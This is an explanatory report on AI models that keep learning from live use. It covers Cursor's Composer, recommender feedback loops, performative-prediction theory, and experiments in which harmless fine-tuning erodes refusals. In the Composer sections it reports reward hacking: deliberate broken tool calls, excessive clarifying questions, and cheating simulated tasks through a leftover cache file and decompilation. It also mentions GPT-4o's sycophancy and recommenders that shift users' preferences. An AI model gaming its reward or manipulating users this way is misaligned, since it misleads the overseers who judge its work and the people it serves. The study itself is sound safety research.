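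Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28 per cent more often, users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13 per cent less often, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3 per cent. These gains are modest. If the company meant a relative increase, and 80 of every 100 edits had survived before, about 82 would survive afterwards. Jackson and colleagues give no number of users and no margins of error, and nobody outside the company has the data to check the results.

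None of Cursor's figures measures a change in norms. A model could improve on all three while becoming more willing to write malware, because a user who asked for malware and got it would keep the code and not complain. The company has not published a comparison of how checkpoints from different months answer the same questionable requests.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer works through tool calls, which are structured commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call, so the model was never penalized for making one. Suppose a successful task scores 1, a failed one −1 and a discarded one 0. If the chance of success is p, a genuine attempt scores 2p − 1 on average, which is negative when p is below one half. On those tasks, the model would do better by making an invalid tool call.

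Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Jackson and colleagues write that it did so "deliberately", but the behaviour requires no intention to cheat. Training made failed attempts less likely but did not discourage broken calls, so broken calls became more common. Tab also earns a reward of 0 for showing nothing, but its engineers wanted it to have that option. Cursor fixed the fault in Composer by counting broken calls as failures. Its engineers have not explained how they discovered the fault.

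In the other reward hack, Composer learned to ask the user clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it had not written. Cursor wants Composer to ask when an instruction is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, the incentive to ask never reversed, however rarely the model edited anything. Without a correction, the rate of editing would have dropped steeply. Staff noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward function, after which the rate stabilised.

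The clarifying questions are the closest thing to norm drift in Cursor's account. Whether to act or ask first is a minor norm, and it shifted during live training without anyone choosing the change. Staff caught the shift because it affected a number they were tracking. If Composer had instead begun to refuse fewer harmful requests, its rate of editing might have risen slightly, and staff could have mistaken that for an improvement.

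### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk, because the model can exploit any weakness in how the company collects and scores its data. But they argue that users make cheating harder to sustain. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users "trying to get things done are less forgiving", so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

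Cursor's examples give this argument little support. People who ran into broken tool calls presumably disliked them, but Cursor was discarding those examples, so their reactions were never used in training. Staff found by monitoring the model that it was asking too many clarifying questions, and the published account does not mention complaints.

Monitoring can expose cheating in simulations too. To train Composer 2.5, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working program and then rewarded the model for rebuilding it. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one such task in which the model found a leftover cache file and used it to work out what a deleted function had looked like. In another case, the model decompiled a program to reconstruct a third-party code library. The company's monitoring tools caught both tricks, with no users involved.

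The argument is stronger for faults that users notice and dislike. If Composer writes code that crashes, the programmer will probably delete it or complain, and either reaction can lower the reward. A simulated task with weak tests might have let the same code through. But the argument holds only if the reward truly captures what users want, a condition that Jackson and colleagues state themselves. If an edit contains a security hole that nobody finds for a month, it will look successful when the company calculates the reward a few hours later.

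Users also will not report faults they like. OpenAI believed that users' approving clicks had helped to make GPT-4o sycophantic, and programmers may well be pleased with an assistant that praises a poor design or skips a tedious safety check. Cursor expects agents to take on longer tasks and feedback to become rarer but clearer, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. This should expose more of the hidden bugs, but it would do little about faults that users like.

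Cursor has also considered tailoring Composer to particular organisations, which would make some of the updates private. Neither of the company's two accounts of live training describes a limit on how much one user or firm can contribute to the shared models.

### Named versions and the sale to SpaceX

Cursor continued to release named versions while it served the more frequent checkpoints. Composer 1.5 used over 20 times as much reinforcement learning as the original, and Composer 2 added further pre-training, according to Cursor's April 2026 announcement of a partnership with SpaceX. Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May. Because the checkpoints changed between these releases, a name such as Composer 1.5 could cover many slightly different sets of weights. But Jackson and colleagues mention the five-hourly checkpoints only in connection with Auto, so programmers who selected a version by name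 may have received a fixed one.

The named versions may also have limited how much live updates could change the model over time. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, the same openly available model it had used for Composer 2. If the company went back to that base instead of continuing from its latest live checkpoint, the new version would not have inherited changes that had built up in the old weights. Some of those changes could still have returned through training data collected from users. Cursor's description of how it trained Composer 2.5 does not mention live updates.

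SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*). In its notice of 14 August, Cursor (2026) promised stronger and cheaper models but did not mention live training. It is unclear whether live training continued. The last firm evidence for it is the March account and the interview with Cassano a few weeks after Composer 2 launched.

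Composer has become less prominent since then. On 8 July Cursor removed its documentation for Composer 1.5 and Composer 2, including the version behind the published A/B results, according to Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026). Cursor said the same month that it would keep offering Composer 2.5 and release new models of that size. But by early November the models menu on its home page, *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software*, listed Grok and no longer listed Composer. The model may still have been available without appearing in the menu.

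On 30 November SpaceX renamed the whole product Grok Build (Engadget, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, 2026). The two companies' product and model-development teams now work together, according to Exame's *Cursor vira Grok Build* (2026), so Cursor would probably no longer make decisions about live training on its own.

The models that Cursor has since built with SpaceX look like fixed releases. Grok 4.5, released in July, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how programmers work with agents. Cursor says Grok 4.6 went through a series of training stages before its release. Grok 4.7 had a longer round of reinforcement learning and came with a model card, and Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* mentions no updates from live use. Programmers still influence these models, but only through the slower cycle of numbered versions. SpaceX may still be updating Tab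 or a version of Composer every few hours without saying so.

### Recommendation systems

Recommendation systems, which choose the videos, posts or advertisements a person sees, have learned from live use for longer than language models have. ByteDance, the company that created TikTok, built one called Monolith. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how the system first trains on stored records of past behaviour and then keeps training after release. One stream of data records what users do, such as clicking or liking, and another records the information the system had when it made the recommendation. Monolith joins the two into training examples, uses them to update one copy of the model, and regularly transfers the changes to the copy that serves users.

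Most of the model consists of embedding tables, which hold a separate row of numbers for each user, video or other item. Every minute or so, Monolith transfers only the rows that have changed. If 100,000 rows changed in a minute, the transfer would be about 400 megabytes, whereas the full model takes up several terabytes. The neural network that all recommendations share changes more slowly, so Monolith updates it once a day, when traffic is low.

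More frequent updates improved predictions. Liu and colleagues trained a model on five days of advertising data, then simulated live updates over two more. Without live updates, the model ranked an advertisement that someone clicked above one that the person did not click about 79.4 per cent of the time. Updating every five hours raised this to 79.66 per cent, every hour to 79.78 and every half hour to 79.80, so five-hour updates gave most of the benefit. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, the researchers reported a much larger improvement, between 14 and 18 per cent on each of seven days, but did not publish the underlying scores.

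ByteDance's Monolith needs fresh data because its users change. Liu and colleagues argue that a person's interests can change within a minute, while patterns in language barely change over centuries. Cursor's own updates had changed its model, Composer, so earlier reactions were out of date and it needed new ones. Each cycle could also adjust every weight in Composer, including those that affect refusals, whereas Monolith's fastest updates mostly revise separate rows for particular people and items.

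A recommendation system has norms in the sense that it favours some kinds of material over others, and these can differ from what its users would choose. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content*, examined Twitter's ranking, which predicted whether a person would engage with a tweet, for instance by replying, retweeting or lingering on it. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking would have shown each of them. For comparison, they took the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about every tweet, with the two sets mixed together.

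Twitter's ranking selected tweets that were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much tweets normally vary). On a bell curve, a shift of that size would place an average selected tweet above about two-thirds of the comparison group. The selected tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24 standard deviations each. Participants said they wanted to see the selected tweets very slightly more overall (by 0.06), but the political ones less (by 0.18). Twitter's own experiments had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the site, so someone who judged it by time spent would have concluded that users liked it, including the political tweets they said they did not want.

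Composer's rewards also come from users' behaviour. A programmer who keeps an edit has probably thought about it more than a Twitter user who lingers on an insulting post, so the gap between what users do and what they would want on reflection may be smaller for code. The gap could be wider for a general chatbot that people use for company or advice.

Asking users what they want is only a partial remedy. Milli and colleagues re-ranked each participant's roughly 20 tweets by whether the person wanted to see more like them. The new selection was less angry and less partisan, but mostly because it removed tweets by the participant's political opponents and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The exercise may have understated what such a ranking could do, because it had so few tweets to choose from, while a platform could look for civil posts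 from opponents among millions.

The audit covered only about two weeks, so it cannot show whether the ranking became more divisive as it kept learning. Its participants were also younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Milli and colleagues point out that a ranking also affects what gets written, because people learn which posts get attention and change what they write. Their new posts then become the system's next training data. Researchers have studied this feedback loop mainly with mathematical models.

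## Mathematical models of a learner that shapes its own data

A bank that judges a loan applicant risky charges more interest, and the higher payments make the applicant more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a prediction like this performative because it influences the outcome it predicts. They analyzed what happens when a developer repeatedly retrains a model on data that the previous version influenced. They tested the theory on credit scoring, but it can also describe a chatbot that learns from people who have adapted to it.

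### When retraining settles

Each round of retraining follows one rule:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here θ is the model's weights and θₜ is their values after t rounds. D(θₜ) is the distribution of data that people produce while that version is in use. Z is one example from it, such as a request with the user's rating, ℓ(Z; θ) is the loss on that example, and E means the average. Each new version is therefore the best fit to the data that people produced while the previous version was in use.

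Whether this process settles depends on three quantities. The first is the sensitivity, ε. If the weights move by a distance of 1, people's reactions move the data by at most ε. The second, γ, is the minimum curvature of the loss, which is shaped like a bowl with the best weights at the bottom. A steep-sided bowl has a large γ. The third, β, limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the data or the weights change.

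Suppose two versions differ by a distance of 1. Their data then differ by at most ε, which changes the slope of the loss by at most βε. If the loss has curvature of at least γ, its minimum moves by at most βε/γ. When ε is below γ/β, this fraction is less than 1, so every round of retraining shrinks the difference between versions. Retraining then converges to a point that Perdomo and colleagues call performatively stable, because retraining there returns the same weights. If the fraction is one half, ten rounds cut the distance to that point to less than a thousandth of what it was.

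If ε is γ/β or more, retraining may still settle, but it is not guaranteed to. In one of their examples, where people react abruptly, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts one half or more, and 1 otherwise. If the model predicts 1, every outcome is 0, so the next version predicts 0. Every outcome is then 1, and the predictions alternate forever.

A stable model is not always the best one. In a version of their coin-tossing example, forecasting heads with probability 0.5 + θ makes the coin land heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2θ. Retraining settles at a forecast of 0.75, which matches the coin's actual probability of heads. But a forecast of 0.83 has a lower average squared error (0.183 against 0.188), even though the actual probability is then only 0.77. The higher forecast is less accurate about the coin's chances, but it biases the coin more towards heads, which makes the outcome easier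 to predict.

Data from outside the loop make settling easier. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), if a share α of the data does not react to the model, the limit on the sensitivity ε rises to γ/((1 − α)β), so drawing half the data from such sources doubles the limit. Old data also help. In *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024) proved that retraining settles for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier versions as well as the latest one, a method similar to replay, the remedy for forgetting.

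Language models break several of the theorem's assumptions. The loss of a large neural network has many valleys instead of a single bowl, so γ has no useful value, and the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) confirms that the guarantee no longer holds if any one assumption fails. The theory also requires the same model to produce the same data whenever a developer deploys it. But users remember earlier versions, read about the model in the news and teach one another tricks, so a chatbot restored to last year's weights would have different conversations than it had then. Live training won't necessarily run out of control, but a developer cannot look up a safe value of ε and would have to measure how the system behaves.

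### A refusal rate that drifts

An example with invented numbers shows how small updates add up. A model refuses 80 per cent of borderline requests, its users' feedback favours refusing 40 per cent, and each update closes 2 per cent of the remaining gap. The first update lowers the rate by 0.8 points, which few people would notice. After n updates the rate is 40 + 40 × 0.98ⁿ per cent. If each update takes five hours, the rate falls to 60 per cent after roughly a week (about 35 updates) and to 45 per cent after three weeks.

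If an anchor also pulls the rate back towards 80 per cent as hard as the users' feedback pulls it towards 40, the rate falls to 60 per cent and stays there however long the updates continue. The anchor limits the loss but does not restore the original norm. To hold the rate at 76 per cent, it would have to pull nine times as hard as the feedback.

These users want a refusal rate of 40 per cent whatever the model does. Real users may get used to what they are given, and in this example ε measures how much their preferred rate changes with the model's. If their preferred rate falls by a quarter of a point for every point the model's rate falls, the model's rate drops past 40 per cent and settles at about 27. If it falls by a full point, users always want a rate 40 points below the current one, and the model's rate falls to zero.

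Users might also have no independent view and approve of whatever rate they are used to, which leaves no gap to close. Without an anchor, nothing outside the loop then fixes the rate, and noise accumulates because each update learns from a limited sample of ratings. If chance typically moves the rate by half a point per update, the typical distance from the starting value is 5 points after 100 updates and about 21 after a year's 1,750. An anchor that moves the rate 2 per cent of the way back to its starting value at each update would hold that distance to about 2.5 points. Linguists use a similar baseline for languages that change by chance when no variant has an advantage. *Neutral evolution* (2011) connects that baseline to models of learning.

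Using the same ratings for one large release does not by itself reduce the drift. If a developer saves up a week's feedback and trains on it with the same 35 steps, the refusal rate still ends at about 60 per cent. Batching makes a small difference when users adapt, because all the ratings in a batch are of the old model. With the quarter-point reaction above, the refusal rate after a week would be 58 per cent with live updates and 60 per cent with the batch.

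Batches help because the developer can intervene between them. Inspectors can notice that the rate has fallen 20 points and reject the release. They can also remove ratings from people who approve of every answer. If the remaining users favour 70 per cent, the same training ends at about 75. Or they can mix in the original examples of refusals as an anchor. A developer who does none of this still gets the drift, but in a single step, much as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

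The example treats a norm as a single number that moves only when users push on it, but experiments have shown that further training on unrelated material can also weaken refusals. The 2 per cent step is a guess.

### A minority that supplies half the ratings

The 40 per cent refusal rate implied by users' feedback may not be what most users want. Suppose a service has 10,000 users, and 1 per cent of them send 100 ratings each while everyone else sends one. The 1 per cent supply just over half of the feedback (10,000 ratings against 9,900). If these heavy users want no refusals at all and the others are content with a rate of 80 per cent, the average weighted by number of ratings is about 40 per cent. The model would then refuse half as often, although 99 per cent of its users were satisfied with it as it was.

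An anchor slows this capture but treats the minority's ratings the same as anyone else's. Counting at most five ratings per person works better here, cutting the heavy users' share to about 5 per cent and raising the favoured rate to 76 per cent. The limit depends on matching accounts to people, since one person with 20 accounts otherwise gets 20 allowances.

Feedback from existing users may also be a poor guide to what other people would want. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, found a trade-off between changing a population and learning from it. In the worst case they analyse, a model's predictions come true among the people in its sample while the wider population does the opposite. A chatbot's regular users might learn to phrase requests to suit it, and the developer could then learn little from their approval about how well the chatbot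 will work for newcomers.

### Selection that narrows a model's output

Feedback can also narrow the range of a model's outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models a system that generates several candidates, lets a user pick one, and trains its next version on the picks. The closer a candidate matches the user's preferences, the more likely the user is to pick it. After each round, those preferences shift slightly towards what the new version typically produces.

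When the system trains only on the picked outputs, any kind of output with a large enough head start takes over completely, and users come to prefer it. The advantage compounds, so if selection raises the odds of one kind of output over another by 10 per cent per round, even odds become 117 to 1 after 50 rounds. With enough reference data from outside the loop mixed in, the system instead settles at the same point wherever it started.

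Wei and colleagues tested this with an image generator and ten classes of image, using a formula in place of human users. When the simulated users began with a preference for aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When they began with a preference for cats, cats came to dominate instead. When real images made up 90 per cent of the training data, the ten classes kept nearly equal shares in both cases.

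The experiment is better evidence about selection than about changing preferences. The simulated users' preferences moved only 1 per cent of the way towards the model's output in each round, and the takeover occurred at other speeds too. Repeated selection by people with fixed tastes could produce much the same collapse. At the settings of the image test, the proof guarantees a single end point only if users' picks make up less than about one ten-billionth of the training data, yet the system was stable with 10 per cent. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds describe the worst case.

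The choice of reference data mattered as well as the amount. The aim was to keep each of four classes at 8 per cent or more of the output. Reference images spread evenly over all ten classes did not achieve this even when they made up half the training data, but a mixture weighted towards the four classes did so with only a third. By the same logic, a developer who wants to preserve refusals may need to replay them at well above their natural share of conversations.

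### Iterated learning

The models so far concern how people react, while a line of work in cognitive science examines what the learner itself contributes. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studies a chain of learners in which each learns a language from the previous learner's sentences and produces sentences for the next. Each learner combines the sentences with a prior, which expresses how readily that learner would adopt each possible language. By Bayes' rule, the probability of language h after seeing sentences d is proportional to P(d | h) × P(h), where P(h) is the prior and P(d | h) is the chance that a speaker of h would produce those sentences.

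Griffiths and Kalish proved that if each learner then picks a language at random according to these probabilities, the chance of finding a given language far down the chain approaches its prior probability. Neither the first speaker's language nor the amount of data passed along affects this limit.

For example, suppose that a learner can adopt a strict or a lenient norm, with a prior of 70 per cent for the strict one. Each learner observes one decision by its predecessor, which reflects the predecessor's norm 90 per cent of the time. If the first teacher is lenient, the chance that the learner is strict is 28 per cent after one generation and 65 per cent after five. It levels off at 70 per cent because the prior influences every learner, while the first teacher directly influences only the first. If decisions reflected the norm 99 per cent of the time, the chance after five generations would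 be only 15 per cent, but it would still level off at 70.

Kalish (2007) confirmed the prediction with people who learned a mathematical relationship from one another's answers. Within a few generations, the answers drifted towards straight rising lines, whatever relationship the first person had seen. *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction* compares a model's successive online updates to such generations. On that analogy, a model that learned mainly from its own earlier output would gradually lose the norms its developer had taught it and acquire the ones its design and training make easiest to learn.

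The analogy to a language model that keeps learning is loose. Griffiths and Kalish assume that every learner has the same prior, but each live update starts from the previous version's weights, so what the model learns easily can change. The assumption fits better if a developer returns to the same base model for each release, as Cursor may have done with Kimi K2.5. Their chain of learners also has no outside source of data, whereas real users supply new requests and opinions, which would influence the model's eventual norms.

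If learners always adopt the most probable language instead of picking one at random, the result depends on the amount of data as well as the prior. *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (2025) describes a method for telling these two patterns apart in language models, so random picking is not a safe assumption. Neural networks are also "far from being idealized Bayesian learners", according to *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024). However, *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites earlier work that found similar dynamics in learners trained by gradient descent, as neural networks are. A drift towards built-in biases is therefore plausible, but exact convergence to a prior should not be expected.

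Griffiths and Kalish point out a further exception, in which a chain gets stuck in a state that no later learner leaves. A model that almost never refuses could come close to such a state. Users cannot approve of refusals they never see, so training on approval alone would do little to bring refusals back.

### Rewards for changing the user

In the coin example, the forecast with the lowest error made the coin more predictable. A system that serves people can sometimes make them more predictable too. A news recommender can predict clicks better by learning what its readers like, or by making their tastes easier to predict. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, investigated which training methods lead a system to improve its predictions in the second way.

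Krueger and colleagues built a test in which an agent chooses between two actions in every round. One action adds half a point to the present reward, and the other adds a full point to the next round's reward. Training counts only the present reward, so the agent should choose the first action, and with an ordinary policy gradient method it did. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many copies of the agent side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Agents in large groups now often chose the second action. The reward was the same, but copies that had been choosing the second action were already receiving its delayed reward when the outer loop compared scores.

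A developer can create a similar outer loop by hand. If it runs several versions of a chatbot for a month and keeps the one whose users are happiest at the end, the comparison favours any version that has made its users easier to please, even if each update rewards only immediate reactions. Another common training method failed the test in three of five runs without any outer loop, so rewarding only immediate results is not a complete safeguard.

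The researchers also simulated a news service in which reading an article increases interest in its topic. Adding the outer loop made predictions improve sooner but shifted readers' interests faster and further. The extra shift appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60 per cent accurate, which suggests that the problem may not appear in weak systems. Krueger and colleagues tried rotating the learners between separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

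In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) measured how much a recommender could harm users by shifting their preferences. Their simulated users' preferences changed over time, and users with certain preferences chose more predictably, which made it easier for a recommender to keep them engaged. The researchers scored each recommender's choices against both the users' preferences at the time and their initial preferences.

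| Recommender | Engagement by current preferences | Engagement by original preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Trained for long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Trained for long-term engagement, with a penalty for shifting preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term system had the highest current engagement, but its recommendations had about zero value when judged by the users' original preferences. Adding the penalty reduced engagement somewhat but kept the recommendations close to what users had first wanted. Not every change of taste is harmful, so Carroll and colleagues also compared the shifts with those under a recommender that chose at random, which they used to approximate how people might change by themselves.

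Both teams built their simulations so that influencing users would increase reward, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real settings may lack this property. Their results show that a system can learn through training to exploit such an incentive, but not how strong the incentive is in practice. Composer's rewards mostly came from reactions within an hour, which leaves little time for a change in the user to increase the reward. GPT-4o's flattery is not a clear case of a model changing its users either, because people already liked praise before they used it. The risk would grow if developers rewarded chatbots for keeping users over months.

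### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, extend the loop from preferences to beliefs. They propose that a language model learns people's opinions, repeats them with apparent authority, and then learns the strengthened opinions again, until a whole population confidently holds a false belief. The same evidence is counted repeatedly because users treat the model as an independent source although it has learned from them, and the developer treats users' opinions as independent although the model has influenced them.

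In the mathematical version, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown number. Each person makes noisy measurements and sees the AI's estimate, which combines the people's estimates. The AI gives each person's stated confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. The group settles on the truth if (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ is at most 1, and on a false value if it is greater. This product measures how much confidence returns to the people after passing through the AI. Above 1, this returned confidence grows exponentially while evidence from the measurements accumulates only at a steady rate, so early errors become permanent.

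With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cross the threshold. For a chatbot with millions of users, much smaller weights would be enough, but Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to place less trust in each member of a larger group. If the AI averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1), and lock-in requires λ₂ to be above 1, which means people would have to trust the AI more than themselves. The result also assumes that nobody ever notices the double counting and that the AI learns nothing from other sources. A language model that can check facts or solve problems independently has evidence that did not come from its users.

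Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played one hundred agents with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an "authority" that had read all the agents' opinions and that they consulted in each round. On all four topics, the agents converged near one end of the scale. In the discussion of Ruth Bader Ginsburg's decision not to retire from the US Supreme Court, the average moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. The model's weights did not change, the agents received no new evidence, and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority. The simulation illustrates the mechanism fairly well but is weak evidence about people, who argue with one another and have other sources.

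For real-world evidence, the team analysed WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through a third-party website over a year. They extracted concepts about morality, politics or religion from users' messages and measured the diversity of these concepts by how far apart they were in a hierarchy of topics. They looked for sudden changes in the diversity trend when the site switched to a new version of GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three switches they could test.

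The other results are less consistent. Over the whole period, the diversity of these concepts fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for other differences, all six estimates pointed to a loss of diversity after version changes, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred.

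Even a real drop would not establish the full loop. Each switch replaced one fixed release with another, and the new version could have differed in style, ability or the tasks it attracted. Researchers cannot tell from the logs whether it had learned from users' earlier conversations. The logs also record what people wrote about, and people can write about a narrower range of topics without firmly holding a false belief. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomized experiments. AI companies could run these on a large scale with their own chatbots, while outside researchers could use a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for only some participants.

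## Experiments on how further training changes a model's norms

To test how training on unrelated material affects refusals, researchers take a safety-trained model, train it further on harmless material such as school mathematics, and then send it harmful requests. They measure the harmful compliance rate, the share of those requests that get a harmful answer. Most papers call this the attack success rate.

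In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples for less than 20 US cents, and it then answered nearly any harmful request. Fine-tuning on harmless collections of instructions and answers also weakened refusals, though less. Later experiments follow the same pattern with newer models and also test remedies.

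### One round of harmless training

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) simulated a company that fine-tunes models on data its customers upload. They first trained LLaMA2-7B, an openly available model with seven billion weights, on 10,000 safety examples. Half paired harmful requests with refusals, and the rest were harmless requests that looked dangerous, included to keep the model from learning to refuse too much. The researchers then trained separate copies on 5,000 grade-school maths problems, 5,000 film-review sentences to label as positive or negative, or 10,000 Python programming tasks. They used Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to assess the answers to three standard sets of harmful requests.

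After ordinary fine-tuning on maths, the model complied with 66 per cent of the harmful requests, compared with 46 per cent after fine-tuning on programming and 6 per cent after film reviews. None of the training data was harmful, so a company that screened it for dangerous content would have found nothing to remove.

The researchers treated the loss of refusals as forgetting and tried several remedies. The most reliable was dark experience replay, which stores a few hundred safety examples and the scores that the safety-trained model gave to each possible next word. While the model learns the new task, the method penalises the squared difference between the model's current scores on those examples and the stored ones.

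Gradient projection also stores safety examples but uses them to correct each weight update. Suppose training on a maths problem would change two weights by (3, −1), while a change in the direction (0, 1) would improve refusals. The two conflict on the second weight, so the method removes that part and applies (3, 0). A third method, learning without forgetting, penalises changes in the model's internal response to the customer's own data and stores no safety examples.

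| Method | Harmful compliance after maths (%) | After film reviews (%) | After programming (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 | 6.2 | 46.4 |
| Dark experience replay | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Gradient projection | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Learning without forgetting | 2.7 | 2.1 | 4.3 |
| Merging the two trained models | 16.0 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | 1.6 | 8.7 |

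Replay, which trains the model on examples of what it should answer, recovered nearly everything in this experiment. Maths accuracy was somewhat lower, at 22.0 per cent against 24.8 with ordinary fine-tuning. Elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to important weights, worked much less well. It left most of the damage from maths training in place and also cut the programming score from 20.7 to 8.5 per cent.

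Replay also coped with hostile data. When a tenth of the customer's examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning produced compliance rates between 77 and 87 per cent, and dark experience replay kept them between 2 and 6. Learning without forgetting did about as well at that level, but on the maths task its rate jumped to 56 per cent when a fifth of the examples were harmful, while replay's was 3.5. (Its published rates are identical for clean data and for data that is one-tenth harmful, on all three tasks, so one set may be a copying error.)

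However, in the runs where a tenth of the data was harmful, the model trained with dark experience replay refused 9 to 16 per cent of harmless requests that resembled dangerous ones, compared with about 1 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Replaying refusals during training can evidently make a model more cautious than its developer intended.

On the maths task, replay also cut harmful compliance from 84 to 7 per cent in Mistral-7B and from 79 to 4 per cent in Gemma-2B, so the benefit isn't limited to LLaMA. The size of the original loss of refusals is harder to generalise, because Alssum and colleagues had done the refusal training themselves, with one round of 10,000 examples, and a commercial model's safety training is presumably more thorough.

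### Four tasks in a row

In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to continued updating. They took three models that already had their developers' safety training and trained each on four tasks in sequence: general instructions (the Dolly collection), maths, medical exam questions and reading comprehension. After each task, they sent the model 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a standard test set, and used Llama Guard to judge the answers.

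Their remedy was to leave out some of the training examples. The size of an example's gradient (the slope of the loss) indicates how strongly that example would change the weights. The method first calculates the loss on every example in a batch and discards those with unusually high or low values. It then calculates the gradient size for each remaining example, finds the median, and trains only on the 20% of the batch closest to it. If five examples had gradients of size 1, 3, 4, 6 and 17, the method would train on the one with size 4.

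In a preliminary test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,000 of the 15,000 examples in the Dolly dataset. Before this training, the model complied with 2.1 per cent of harmful requests. Afterwards, it complied with 12.7 per cent when the examples were chosen at random, 18.4 per cent when they were those with the largest gradients, and 5.8 per cent when their gradients were near the median. The three selection methods ranked in the same order for LLaMA-3.1-8B.

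The examples with the largest gradients were benign. Many asked the model to classify something or to answer a question from a given text, and the answers averaged only 11.5 tokens. A safety-trained model tends to answer at length, so learning to answer in one or two words requires a large change. The researchers suspect that such changes partly reverse the safety training and return the model to its pre-training habits. Their evidence is fairly weak. Models trained on the large-gradient examples ended up closer to the original pre-trained model, but the correlations between the size of a gradient and its direction were modest and appeared in different parts of the two networks.

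The film review task in *Unforgotten Safety* fits this explanation poorly. Labelling a sentence as positive or negative also takes a very short answer, yet training on it did the least damage of the three tasks. Perhaps the model learned the format within a few updates and the gradients then shrank. Or it may have started giving one-word replies to harmful requests too, which Llama Guard would probably classify as safe. Neither study tested these possibilities.

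The results for the full sequence are averages over the four stages and three repetitions.

| Method | Harmful compliance, Qwen2.5-7B (%) | LLaMA-3.1-8B (%) | Qwen3-4B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 36.7 | 44.2 | 16.6 |
| Random selection | 31.1 | 31.9 | 11.8 |
| Penalty for diverging from the original model's answers | 33.5 | 43.6 | 17.8 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4 | 40.2 | 14.1 |
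| Separate, non-overlapping adapters | 16.5 | 23.3 | 6.8 |
| Selection near the median gradient | 10.2 | 18.3 | 6.0 |

Random selection helped a little, so part of the method's benefit comes from training on fewer examples and the rest from which examples are chosen. Capping the size of each update, a common precaution, lowered Qwen2.5-7B's rate only to 31.2 per cent, because the troublesome examples still determined the direction of the updates. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients protected refusals even better but lowered task performance by one or two points. Selecting examples increases training time by about half.

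Bach and colleagues left replay out of their comparison because it needs a stock of refusals, which selection does not. Selection left a good deal of damage, whereas replay left almost none in the other study, but the two studies used different models and tests. Nobody has yet compared the best remedies from the two studies on the same tasks.

The order of the tasks made a large difference. When the researchers moved the medical questions ahead of the maths, LLaMA-3.1-8B's average rate fell from 43.6 to 11.0 per cent under the divergence penalty and from 18.3 to 1.0 per cent under selection. A developer whose model learns from live use can't choose the order in which requests arrive, and these results suggest that two identical models could lose their refusals at quite different speeds depending on that order.

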